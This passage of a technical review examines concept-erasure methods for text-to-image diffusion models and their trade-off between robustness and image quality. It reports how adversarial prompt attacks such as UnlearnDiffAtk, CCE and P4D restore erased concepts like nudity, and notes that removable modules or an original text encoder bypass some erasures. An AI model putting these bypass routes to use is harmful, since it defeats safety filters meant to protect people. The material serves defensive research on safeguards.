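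The best evidence that real concepts overlap in this way comes from Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They recorded the activations that different prompts produce in one of the denoiser's cross-attention layers, where the text vectors influence the image. The activations of all prompts that produce a horse form the horse's region. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of that region, slightly enlarged, that overlaps the regions of other concepts. To estimate $\kappa$, they counted the target's samples that lie close to a sample of a neighbouring concept, where "close" means within the median distance between the target's own samples. The estimate is 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

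They then erased these five concepts with thirteen methods. STEREO, which trains adversarially, removed the named concept almost completely. Indirect prompts, such as one that mentions a jockey and a racetrack but no horse, recovered it 3.5% of the time. But STEREO's average score for preserving neighbouring concepts was 18.0. The score fell steadily as overlap increased, from 31.96 after erasing castles to 1.81 after erasing dogs. SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding during generation without changing the weights, scored 85.1 for neighbours, but indirect prompts still recovered the erased concept 24.5% of the time.

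The overlap explanation predicts the steady fall, but it fits the castle result less well. By the estimate, only about a quarter of the castle's region overlaps with its neighbours, yet the model treated with STEREO lost most of its ability to draw those neighbours. The estimate is a lower bound, so the true overlap may be greater, but STEREO probably also does damage unrelated to overlap. Because Wang and colleagues compared whole methods, their results don't show how much of STEREO's damage comes from its adversarial prompts.

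The overlap need not come from the text encoder. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, the text embeddings of nine out of ten concepts overlap with others by the same kind of estimate. But one of the text encoders in the newer model FLUX shows no measurable overlap for any of five concepts, and erasure still harms neighbouring concepts in that model.

Quality may also fall because the adversarial prompts don't match the target concept well. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that an attack optimised on only a few samples yields embeddings that represent the concept poorly. If so, some of the training suppresses content outside the concept, which harms other images and adds little robustness. The paper uses this argument to motivate its own method, S-GRACE, so the argument needs independent testing.

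### Where the erasure target lies

Li and colleagues blame the erasure target. ESD computes it from a single word, and they argue that a badly chosen word makes it necessary to change the model drastically. Their evidence is the comparison of "nudity" with four related words, for which they used three squared distances between noise predictions:

$$d_0(i,j)=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_T\mid c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_T\mid c_j)\rVert_2^2$$

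$$d_1(i,j)=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(x_T\mid c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_T\mid c_j)\rVert_2^2$$

$$d_2(i,j)=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(x_T\mid c_i)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_T\mid c_j^*)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $d_0$ is the distance between two words in the original model, and $d_1$ compares the erased model's response to one word with the original's response to the same or another word. $d_2$ compares the erased model's predictions for a plain word and for an adversarial prompt $c_j^*$ built from a word. All three use only time step $T$, when the latent is pure noise.

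In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" are close together and some way from "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". This fits the earlier finding that ESD moved only the first two words, as measured by $d_1$. For all five words, $d_2$ stayed small. Li and colleagues infer that adversarial prompts lie near the centre of the group and that "nudity" lies off to one side. A target computed from "nudity" would then remove only part of the group's meaning. To remove the rest, training would have to move the model so far from the original that unrelated concepts suffer. Li and colleagues describe the central step in this argument as a guess.

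The small $d_2$ is hard to reconcile with a successful attack. If ESD has moved the response to "nudity" far from the original, and an adversarial prompt has restored the original response, then the erased model must respond very differently to the two prompts, which makes $d_2$ large. But Li and colleagues read a small $d_2$ as a sign of vulnerability. The conflict may arise because $d_2$ is measured at a single time step while the attack works over many, but $d_2$ alone is still not a reliable measure of robustness.

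They also prove a lower bound on how far successful erasure must move a prediction. Let $\Delta_T$ be the squared distance, at step $T$, between the original prediction for the concept and the erasure target, and suppose that training has brought the erasure loss down to at most $\delta<\Delta_T$. Then

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_T\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_T\mid c_e)\rVert_2^2\;\ge\;\big(\sqrt{\Delta_T}-\sqrt{\delta}\big)^2$$

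By the triangle inequality, if the new prediction is close to the target and the target is far from the old prediction, the new prediction must be far from the old one. With $\Delta_T=100$ and $\delta=4$, for example, the new prediction has moved by a squared distance of at least 64. ESD's usual setting, $\eta=1$, requires a large move because it puts the target twice as far from the old prediction as the blank prompt's prediction is.

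The bound applies only to the erased prompt, not to synonyms, adversarial prompts or unrelated images, and a large change in one prediction does not imply a large change in the weights. The proof also has a gap because $\delta$ limits the loss averaged over all time steps, but the conclusion concerns step $T$ alone. With $N$ equally weighted steps, the error at one of them can reach $N\delta$ while the average stays at $\delta$. The inequality holds if both sides are averages over time steps.

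The most direct test is to change the target and measure quality. Removing the learned target from AEGIS, Li and colleagues' full method, raised ASR from 8.45% to 52.11% but barely changed FID, from 17.43 to 17.54. The rise in ASR is good evidence that the target matters for robustness. The FID result is only weak evidence on whether a bad target lowers quality, because both versions also penalized weight changes, which would limit any such damage.

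### Erasure and retention pull in opposite directions

Another explanation looks at individual training steps. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r$ the gradient of a retention loss $\mathcal{L}_r$. A small step of size $\alpha$ that reduces the erasure loss changes the retention loss as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_r(\theta-\alpha g_e)\approx\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\alpha\,\langle g_r,g_e\rangle$$

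If the erasure and retention gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their inner product is negative, and a step that improves erasure makes retention worse.

Li and colleagues computed this cosine for each layer of the denoiser and averaged it across layers during training. They describe it as negative throughout many iterations in the main text, but as negative at some steps in the appendix. Either way, the result is weak evidence about image quality, because their retention loss, $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2$, penalizes distance from the original weights. Its gradient, $\theta-\theta_0$, does not depend on any retained prompt.

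A negative cosine is almost inevitable with that penalty. If the weights moved only by plain gradient steps on the erasure loss, $\theta-\theta_0$ would equal $-\alpha$ times the sum of all earlier erasure gradients, so the cosine would be negative whenever the next gradient pointed in roughly the same direction as that sum. The finding shows that erasure keeps pushing the weights away from their starting values, which could happen without harming any unrelated images.

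Research on language models offers more direct evidence. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) compares the gradients of the forgetting and retention tasks themselves and reports a negative average cosine for every method tested. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), the inner product of the gradients also determines the minimum retention a model must give up for a given amount of forgetting. (The signs are reversed in that paper. Forgetting there means raising the loss on the data to be forgotten, so a positive product indicates conflict.)

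The two objectives may conflict in only part of the update. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the unlearning gradient into directions and proves that, along any direction where the conflict is strong enough, a step that improves one objective must worsen the other. Steps along the remaining directions may still improve one objective without worsening the other, and methods that adjust conflicting gradients try to find such steps.

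When Zhang and colleagues added a retention loss, ASR climbed back towards ESD's level. Conflict between the objectives would explain this well, since the retention loss's gradient would oppose some of the changes that had made the model robust. It would explain less well why quality fell when they first added adversarial training. Plain ESD should face the same kind of conflict, so the inner attack would have to make the conflict stronger. Testing this would require measuring the cosine on retained prompts during two otherwise identical runs, one with the attack and one without.

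### The comparison with image classifiers

Adversarial training has a similar drawback in image classification, where it often makes a classifier less accurate on normal images. Zhang and colleagues cite two ways researchers have reduced this loss of accuracy. TRADES, a 2019 method, is designed to balance accuracy and robustness better, and researchers later found that extra unlabelled images can improve both.

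The second finding inspired AdvUnlearn's retention loss, and the two are closely alike in one respect, which is that a model supplies the training targets for extra inputs. A model can label the unlabelled images itself, while the frozen original model supplies the noise predictions that the trained model should match on retained prompts, so those prompts need no pictures. In both cases, the extra inputs are easy to obtain and constrain the model where the main loss does not.

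Extra data improved both accuracy and robustness in classifiers, but in the nudity experiment the retained prompts improved quality and removed most of the gain in robustness. This is probably because the two problems have different goals. A slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier should give the same answer for both pictures, and learning more about cats can help with each. Erasure requires the model to change its response to some prompts and keep it for others. More examples of what to keep don't teach it what to remove, and examples close to the erased concept may reteach part of it.

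The attacks differ too. Researchers who attack a classifier usually limit the change to an image so that its true label stays the same. A search over prompt embeddings can't ensure this, because the resulting vector has no agreed meaning, so nobody can inspect it and decide whether the model should suppress it. TRADES and similar methods are therefore a good source of training techniques, but their success with classifiers is weak evidence about how much robust erasure must reduce output quality.

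### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Several papers claim to prove that erasure always has some downside. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, state that the damage to unrelated images plus a multiple of the remaining information about the concept can never fall below some positive constant. They only sketch a proof, which appeals to the model's limited capacity. They don't calculate the constants, so a developer can't use the claim to judge whether the downside would be noticeable.

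*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an upper bound on how much useful information a learned representation can keep once it contains no information about a concept. Removing all information about a concept is stricter than what concept erasure usually requires, since a model can stop drawing horses and still hold traces of the concept that a probe would detect.

The result of Wang and colleagues comes closest to the question. They call erasure $\varepsilon$-robust if, for every possible prompt, the probability that the image shows the concept is at most $\varepsilon$. They measure damage by $\gamma$, a limit on how far the activations for other concepts' prompts move on average. Their theorem states that

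$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activations change. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the minimum displacement is $0.729/L$ for horses and $0.243/L$ for castles, using the estimated values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0$ it is zero, so the theorem allows a fully separate concept to be erased without any damage.

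The theorem rests on assumptions that Wang and colleagues tested only in part. The proof assumes that $L$ holds when the same prompt goes to both the original model and the erased one, but they acknowledge that they estimated $L$ by varying prompts within the original model. If the true $L$ is much larger, the minimum damage is much smaller.

$\gamma$ measures how much the activations inside the network change. A model could respond to "donkey" with different activations and still draw a good donkey. Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem therefore sets no minimum for FID and no maximum for the number of neighbouring concepts a model can still draw.

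The definition of robustness also limits how much the theorem can explain about existing models. Because $\varepsilon$ covers every prompt, a single adversarial prompt that reliably restores the concept pushes $\varepsilon$ close to 1, where the minimum damage is close to zero. UnlearnDiffAtk still defeats AdvUnlearn's nudity model on 21.13% of test prompts. If some of those prompts work reliably, the theorem's minimum damage for that model is close to zero, and most of its quality loss must have other causes, which better training might remove.

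## Choosing the retained prompts and their weight

Written out in full, AdvUnlearn's outer loss is the ESD loss plus a weighted retention term:

$$\ell_u(\theta,c^*)=\ell_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c\sim\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{retain}}}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid\tilde c)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the retain set and $\gamma$ is the weight on the term. The two models are identical when training starts, so the term and its gradient are both zero, and only the erasure objective affects the first update. Once the prediction for "a photo of a bicycle" has drifted, the term pulls it back, more strongly the further it has drifted.

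To build the retain set, Zhang and colleagues put class names from ImageNet or COCO into the template "a photo of [object class]" and had a large language model pick out prompts related to the erased concept, which they excluded. The final set has 243 distinct prompts. Each of the 1,000 iterations uses five of them at random, so the model meets each prompt about 21 times. The weight is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. (COCO's standard labels cover only 80 kinds of object, too few for 243 prompts from a single template, so anyone repeating the work should take the list from the released code.)

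### The weight as a dial

For the denoiser, adding the retention term restored most of the lost image quality but removed most of the added robustness. With the term, adversarial training is about 8 percentage points more robust than plain ESD and its FID is 1.7 worse, which is a poor result for 30,000 attack steps. Zhang and colleagues report only one such run, and a smaller weight might have kept more of the robustness.

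For the text encoder, which gives a better balance, several weights were tested for erasing nudity. The CLIP score was 0.282 and ASR 13.18% at $\gamma=0.1$, 0.290 and 21.13% at 0.3, and 0.300 and 36.63% at 0.7. Raising the weight therefore improves quality but reduces robustness, and the tradeoff worsens as the weight increases. Each gain of 0.001 in CLIP score adds about one percentage point to ASR between 0.1 and 0.3, and about one and a half between 0.3 and 0.7.

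With about 142 test prompts, the step from $\gamma=0.1$ to $\gamma=0.3$ could be partly chance, but the rise from 0.1 to 0.7 is too large for chance to explain. At $\gamma=0.7$, the top of the range, the model nearly matches plain ESD's CLIP score of 0.302 and has half of ESD's ASR.

A one-variable example shows why the weight acts as a dial, and why its effect depends on the prompts. Let $s$ be how far training moves the model along one internal direction, with $s=1$ for full erasure, and suppose that this shifts the prediction for a retained prompt by $\rho s$. Training then minimises

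$$(1-s)^2+\gamma\rho^2s^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+\gamma\rho^2}$$

If $\rho=1$, weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 stop the erasure when it is 91%, 77% and 59% complete. If $\rho=0.2$, it reaches 97% even with a weight of 0.7. A retained prompt that shares little with the target hardly limits the erasure, but it also does little to protect anything near the target. A real model has many directions, and erasure can use those that the retained prompts don't, so the example describes only the directions where the two goals conflict.

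*RASteer* (2026) describes the same conflict in a method that steers a model's activations instead of fine-tuning its weights. When the target overlaps with a retained concept's direction, fully protecting that direction weakens the erasure. The method therefore measures the overlap and sets a single weight for all the retained directions to balance erasure against preservation.

### How a retained prompt can bring the concept back

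Zhang and colleagues also compared four retain sets of equal size, drawn from two sources, with and without the language model's filter. The table adds the other two weights from the sweep, on the assumption that the comparison used the default weight of 0.3.

| Retained prompts | $\gamma$ | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, filtered | 0.1 | 13.18% | – | 0.282 |
| COCO, filtered | 0.3 | 21.13% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
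| COCO, filtered | 0.7 | 36.63% | – | 0.300 |
| COCO, unfiltered | 0.3 | 38.03% | 18.85 | 0.293 |
| ImageNet, filtered | 0.3 | 45.07% | 19.10 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, unfiltered | 0.3 | 51.41% | 19.09 | 0.301 |

At a fixed weight, the choice of prompts changes ASR by 30 points while FID stays between 18.85 and 19.34. Judged by FID, the filtered COCO prompts barely reduce image quality, but CLIP scores fall along with ASR. Much of ImageNet's apparent weakness reflects a different tradeoff between robustness and CLIP score. Filtered COCO prompts at $\gamma=0.7$ have about the same CLIP score as filtered ImageNet prompts at 0.3, and at that level the gap in ASR shrinks from 24 points to 8.

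The evidence that filtering helps is stronger for COCO. Filtered prompts at a weight of 0.7 match the ASR of unfiltered prompts at 0.3, with a clearly higher CLIP score (0.300 against 0.293).

Unfiltered prompts can weaken erasure because the retention term takes its targets from the original model. If the original model sometimes draws bare skin for a harmless-looking prompt, the retention term trains the new model to keep doing so. The erasure loss trains the new model to suppress the same features, and an attacker can exploit any that remain by finding another prompt that triggers them.

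Zhang and colleagues use a language model to filter the retained prompts. When the erased concept is an object, they instruct the language model to flag prompts likely to produce the object or anything its synonyms name. Nudity can appear in an image even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so for nudity they instruct it to flag any prompt likely to lead to sensitive images, such as one that emphasizes attractive clothing.

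The paper doesn't list the prompts that the filter removed. Most COCO classes are things like bicycles and bowls, so the filter can't have removed many, and those were probably the "person" prompts. If so, a handful of prompts accounts for 17 points of attack success rate, and removing them also removed the protection for ordinary pictures of people.

The developer could filter the candidate prompts more directly by generating 20 images from each with the original model, running the concept detector on them, and dropping any prompt that produces the concept even once. For 243 prompts, that is 4,860 images, about half as many as one FID test needs.

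A model can easily recover an erased concept when it is fine-tuned again. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that after MACE had erased automobiles from a model, further fine-tuning led it to draw an automobile for the prompt "A photo of an airplane". In a test with ten erased celebrities, 1,000 fine-tuning steps on only 50 samples restored 16% of the erased content by the paper's measure, and more samples or steps restored more. This is indirect evidence about AdvUnlearn, because its erasure loss continues to counteract such recovery.

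### What a small retain set leaves out

Li and colleagues argue that no small retain set can represent Stable Diffusion's enormous and varied training data. They tested this on their own method, AEGIS, by replacing its penalty on weight changes with retained COCO prompts. FID worsened from 17.43 to 18.15 and CLIP score from 0.305 to 0.295. This is consistent with their argument but doesn't establish it, because they changed the kind of constraint rather than the size of the retain set. ASR rose only from 8.45% to 9.93%, which probably means the attack succeeded on two more prompts, so retained data doesn't necessarily undo robustness when the rest of the method is strong.

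Zhang and colleagues defend their small set by saying that it is meant to preserve general image generation, not to train the model on particular objects. They point to good pictures for test prompts outside the set, such as a toilet and a cassette player. COCO has a toilet class, so that example counts only if the filter had removed it. A few good pictures of objects far from the target also don't show that concepts close to it survive, which is where the objection matters most. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that erasing one fine-grained concept can weaken neighbouring categories, and a list of everyday objects may contain none of those categories.

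### Searching for the concepts that erasure harms most

If a retain set has to be small, it should contain the concepts that erasure is most likely to damage. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) looked for these concepts in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* by generating 200 images per concept before and after an erasure and comparing the CLIP scores. Erasing nudity harmed "men", "women" and "person" and left "a photo" and the blank prompt almost untouched. Erasing garbage trucks harmed boats, cars and buses. Many earlier methods protect only a neutral prompt such as "a photo", which was at little risk by this measure.

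Guessing the vulnerable concepts from word similarity doesn't work well. Apart from "naked", the blank prompt was the closest to "nudity" in the text encoder's space of all the concepts they compared, yet its CLIP score dropped least. Bui and colleagues therefore search for the vulnerable concept during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{c_a\in\mathcal{R}}\;\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_n)\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(c_a)\big\rVert_2^2$$

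The first term trains the model to respond to the erased concept $c_e$ as the original model responds to a neutral prompt $c_n$. The second protects $c_a$, the concept in the candidate list $\mathcal{R}$ whose prediction has moved furthest from the original model's. This inner search is adversarial, but it selects the concept that erasure has damaged most so that training can repair it, whereas AdvUnlearn's inner search finds prompts that restore the erased concept.

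An unrestricted search over embeddings drifted towards plain backgrounds in the object's colours. Bui and colleagues instead search a list of the 100 words closest to the target out of 3,000 common English words, or 50 for nudity. They give each word a weight, adjust the weights in two gradient steps per search, and sample a word using Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation that lets gradients pass through the sampling.

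In their main test they erased five of ten ImageNet classes at once, repeated this for four different groups of five, and used a classifier to look for the objects in the images:

| Model | Erased objects not recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% |

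Adversarial preservation keeps 11 points more than Concept Ablation, the next best method, but still loses 23 points against the original. The gain is about as large as the reported spread in either method's results (around 10 points), so four groups are too few to estimate its size precisely. For nudity, a detector flagged 3.64% of adversarial preservation's images from the I2P prompts, and its FID was 15.52, compared with 5.32% and 17.14 for ESD. Its advantage was less clear for artists' styles, because UCE changed images in other styles less.

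The results also depend on how the search is run. In one comparison, raising the number of search steps from two to eight cut recognition of the other objects from 63.80% to 54.12%. Drawing candidates from the text encoder's own vocabulary, with nonsense tokens removed, raised recognition to 69.24% but slightly weakened erasure.

Bui and colleagues report no test with adversarial prompts. Their candidate list for nudity excludes only the target itself, so it still contains "naked", "sexual" and "breast". Erasing nudity strongly affects "naked", so the search may well select it, and the second term would then preserve the original model's response to a synonym of the erased concept. Their low detection rate suggests that this does little harm on ordinary prompts, but it might do more under attack. Anyone who combines this search with adversarial training should screen the candidates first.

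Other studies differ on whether to concentrate on vulnerable concepts. *SPEED* (2025), a method that edits weights by formula, computes a trial erasure, measures how far each retained concept would shift, and keeps only those that shift more than average. It drops the rest because each further constraint leaves less room for the erasure. In *Boosting Alignment for Post-Unlearning Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ko, Li and colleagues (2024) found that broader coverage worked better on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Using 50 examples from each of the nine remaining classes preserved the model better than using the examples most similar to the erased class.

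The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A retained set can cover all nine classes, but it can't cover everything Stable Diffusion can generate. Similarity to the target is also a poor predictor of which prompts erasure will damage, as the blank prompt showed. For Stable Diffusion, Ko and colleagues stay near the target. They have a language model write varied prompts about the erased concept and then remove every reference to it, which keeps the settings and other things that usually appear with the concept.

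For objects, it seems best to retain a broad range of prompts plus a few for closely related concepts that can't contain the target. *SELECT* (2025) builds its retention set from such related concepts, which it calls sibling exclusive counterfactuals, and reports stronger erasure than with fixed general anchors. A tow truck is a good sibling for a garbage truck, since a picture of one is not a picture of the other. Nudity is harder to separate this way, because "person" is the concept that most needs protection, but retaining it is also likely to help nudity return. More specific prompts, such as a person in a winter coat, might preserve the model's ability to generate people with less risk of this, though this needs testing.

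### Choosing without the test attack

Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk an unseen attack because training uses a different loss. But they chose $\gamma=0.3$ because it balanced CLIP score and ASR in their sweep, and they measure ASR with UnlearnDiffAtk unless they say otherwise. They don't mention using a separate set of prompts to choose the weight. The attack therefore influenced the choice of weight even though the model wasn't trained on it, so the reported ASR of 21.13% may be slightly optimistic.

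A developer can choose the weight without running any attack. In the sweep, CLIP score and ASR both rose with $\gamma$, so the smallest weight that meets a minimum CLIP score should also be the most robust of those that meet it. Of the three weights above, that is 0.3 for a minimum of 0.290 and 0.7 for a minimum of 0.300. At the reported 78.57 seconds per iteration, each full run takes about 22 hours on one RTX A6000, so a developer can realistically try only a few well-spaced values.

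The quality check also needs its own prompts. COCO captions overlap with a retain set made from COCO's object names, so the developer should add prompts for concepts that are close to the target but not in the retain set. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) offers two further checks. One uses PickScore and ImageReward, two models that estimate human preferences, to score images generated from 30,000 COCO captions. The other uses prompts that name the erased concept, and a vision-language model checks whether the images still show everything else in the prompt, such as the parking lot in "garbage truck in a parking lot".

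Comparing retain sets requires an attack, since two sets with equal CLIP scores can differ in ASR. The developer can compare them using P4D on one group of prompts, and keep UnlearnDiffAtk and a second group for the final test. PEZ and PH2P succeed too rarely to separate good sets from bad ones. CCE is also worth holding back for the final test, because a retain set that looks safe under one attack may not be safe under another. Against AdvUnlearn's style and object models, CCE succeeded on 24% to 48% of prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk on 2% to 14%. Before comparing attack results, the developer should adjust each set's weight until the CLIP scores match.

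## Choosing which part of the model to train

The ESD and attack losses depend only on the noise the model predicts. A developer can therefore lower the ESD loss by training the denoiser, the text encoder or a small added module. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, AdvUnlearn achieves its best measured balance between robustness and output quality when it trains the text encoder. That choice leaves the denoiser unchanged, so it can still generate the erased concept if it receives the right input.

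Let $f_\phi(c)$ be the vectors that a text encoder with weights $\phi$ produces for prompt $c$. Let $H_\theta$ be the set of vectors from which a denoiser with weights $\theta$ draws the concept. Leaving aside the random starting noise, an adversarial prompt $c'$ succeeds when

$$f_\phi(c')\in H_\theta$$

Training the denoiser can shrink $H_\theta$. Training the text encoder leaves $H_\theta$ unchanged but makes it harder for prompts to reach it.

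### The denoiser and the text encoder compared

Zhang and colleagues had practical reasons to try the text encoder. It has fewer parameters than the denoiser, so they expected it to converge faster, and other models might be able to reuse it. They tested both components in erasing nudity:

| Method | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
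| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Switching from ESD to AdvUnlearn changes ASR and FID fairly little on the U-Net, but on the text encoder it raises ASR by 18 points and lowers FID by almost 40.

Every prompt passes through the text encoder, so ESD can easily change the vectors for kitchens and buses along with those for nudity. The resulting model has an ASR of 3.52%, but it is also much worse at drawing other things. The retention loss limits this damage but weakens the erasure, as it did on the U-Net. Even so, the text-encoder version remains far more robust than either U-Net version.

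The test doesn't show how much the inner attack contributes when the text encoder is trained, because AdvUnlearn adds both the attack and the retention loss to ESD, and the comparison has no text-encoder run with only one of them. Zhang and colleagues found that a weaker training attack left the encoder less robust, which suggests that the attack matters. Training the encoder with ESD and the retention loss alone would show how much the attack adds, and would take less compute because it needs no attack steps.

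The developer must also choose how many of the encoder's layers to train. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues found that training more layers, starting from the first, increased robustness but slightly lowered CLIP score. Training only the first few layers did not protect the model well enough. For styles and objects, training the first layer alone gave satisfactory robustness and quality. A developer who wants to erase a church or a painter's style can therefore start with one layer and add more only if the model fails the attack tests.

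### Moving a trained encoder to another model

Models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.x often use the same kind of text encoder, so a developer can replace theirs with one that AdvUnlearn has already trained. Zhang and colleagues moved their nudity encoder from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to three other models without further training:

| Model | ASR, original encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn encoder | FID, original → AdvUnlearn | CLIP score, original → AdvUnlearn |
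|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 → 19.27 | 0.311 → 0.289 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 → 27.40 | 0.312 → 0.295 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 → 24.47 | 0.314 → 0.298 |

The encoder works as well in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as in the model it was trained with. In two customised models, it removes only about a third of the successful attacks (DreamShaper) and about half (Protogen). FID rises more in these two models than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and CLIP score falls almost as much as it does there, so the damage to quality carries over more fully than the protection.

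This pattern makes sense if customisation changed the denoiser. The encoder learned to keep prompts out of $H_\theta$ for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but a different denoiser may draw nudity from vectors that gave harmless images with the original. Anyone who reuses an encoder should repeat the attack test on the new model, and may need to continue the adversarial training with the new denoiser.

### Receler's added modules

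*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the existing weights fixed and inserts a small network, called an eraser, after each cross-attention layer of the U-Net. Each eraser adds a correction $o^l$ to the output of its layer $l$. Together, the erasers add only 0.37% to the U-Net's parameters. Training alternates between fitting the erasers with the ESD loss and searching for adversarial prompt vectors.

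Receler protects other content by limiting where in the image the erasers act, so it needs no retained prompts. The original model's cross-attention maps show which areas respond to the concept's words. A mask $M$ is 1 in those areas and 0 elsewhere, and the penalty applies to any correction outside them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Reg}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert o^l\odot(1-M)\big\rVert^2$$

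Here $L$ is the number of layers, and $\odot$ denotes multiplication of the values at each position. Masking should work best for objects that fill only part of an image. A painter's style can cover the whole image, in which case the mask would exclude little.

After Receler erased nudity, the model's FID on 30,000 COCO captions was 14.10 and its CLIP score was 0.3102, compared with 14.27 and 0.3132 for the original model. Miksa and colleagues report nearly the same scores for the original model, but 15.84 and 0.2927 for AdvUnlearn. Receler therefore seems to preserve ordinary images much better.

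It also seems to be less robust. The P4D attack succeeded on 31.2% of nudity prompts against Receler and 54.3% against ESD, so Receler cut the success rate by less than half. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn cut it by almost three-quarters compared with ESD. The two sets of tests used different prompts, so this comparison is rough.

Huang and colleagues tested each part of the method by erasing the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. A detector then looked for the erased class in images from paraphrased prompts, and for the other nine classes in images that should contain them:

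| Part trained | Mask penalty | Adversarial prompts | Erased class detected | Other classes detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | No | No | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers | No | No | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers | Yes | No | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers | No | Yes | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Erasers | Yes | Yes | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Training a small module instead of all the weights improves retention by only 2.2 points. Adversarial prompts reduce retention by 1.2 points without the mask penalty but increase it by 2.3 points with the penalty. Adversarial training therefore doesn't have to reduce quality if something restricts what it can change. However, these differences are small and are between single sets of runs, and the paraphrases test ordinary erasure, not robustness to optimised prompts.

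On the other nine classes, the complete method still scores almost 6 points below the original model's 87.9%. COCO scores alone would not have shown this loss.

Added modules and retrained text encoders leave the original denoiser unchanged. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the files can remove the modules or use the original encoder. Both approaches are therefore better suited to a company that runs the model on its own servers.

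### What the denoiser still knows

The main objection to training the text encoder is that it may stop prompts from producing a concept while the denoiser can still draw it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that steer generation away from a concept from methods that make the model less able to produce it. An AdvUnlearn text encoder can only steer generation away, because the denoiser is unchanged.

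Attacks that use continuous embeddings give the objection some support, since CCE defeats AdvUnlearn's nudity model more often than the word-based UnlearnDiffAtk does (39.44% against 21.13%). But the vector that CCE learns still passes through the trained encoder. Unless CCE has taught the model the concept again, its successes show that this encoder, although it blocks many attacks, can still produce vectors in $H_\theta$ and so give access to the denoiser's knowledge.

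Audits that bypass the text test the denoiser more directly. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, check whether an erased model can regenerate pictures of the concept without a text prompt. *VisualErase*, from the same group, applies this audit to several methods:

| Model | Van Gogh's style recovered | Nudity recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 76.0% | 42.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 68.0% | 44.9% |
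| ESD | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| STEREO | 46.0% | 47.5% |

For nudity, the audit barely distinguishes the erased models from the original. (Xiang and colleagues give much higher nudity rates, such as 92.37% for AdvUnlearn, because they use NudeNet. *VisualErase* uses a stricter evaluator after finding that NudeNet often flags images that aren't explicit.)

AdvUnlearn's result is almost entirely predictable, because the method leaves the denoiser unchanged and the audit gives it a blank prompt. The results for ESD and STEREO are more informative, because both methods train the denoiser and the concept is still recoverable. Training the denoiser is therefore not enough if the loss changes only how it responds to text.

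These audits can also give false positives. Xiang and colleagues found that an earlier version of their audit "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The corrected version recovered it in none. But a trained network might still regenerate a picture of something it had never seen, through its general ability to generate images. A model trained on similar data without the concept would be a stronger control.

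The audit also starts from a picture of the concept, so anyone using it as an attack would already have one. Its results are better evidence of what the model retains than of what a typical user could obtain.

### Which denoiser weights matter

If the developer trains the denoiser, the choice of layers affects how easily the erased concept can be recovered. Lu and colleagues compared two versions of ESD without adversarial training, one that trains only the cross-attention layers and one that isn't restricted to them. They averaged the results over 13 objects and styles. A learned embedding recovered the concept in 65.9% of images from the restricted version and 31.8% from the unrestricted version. Recognition of unrelated concepts was almost the same (71.3% and 70.4%).

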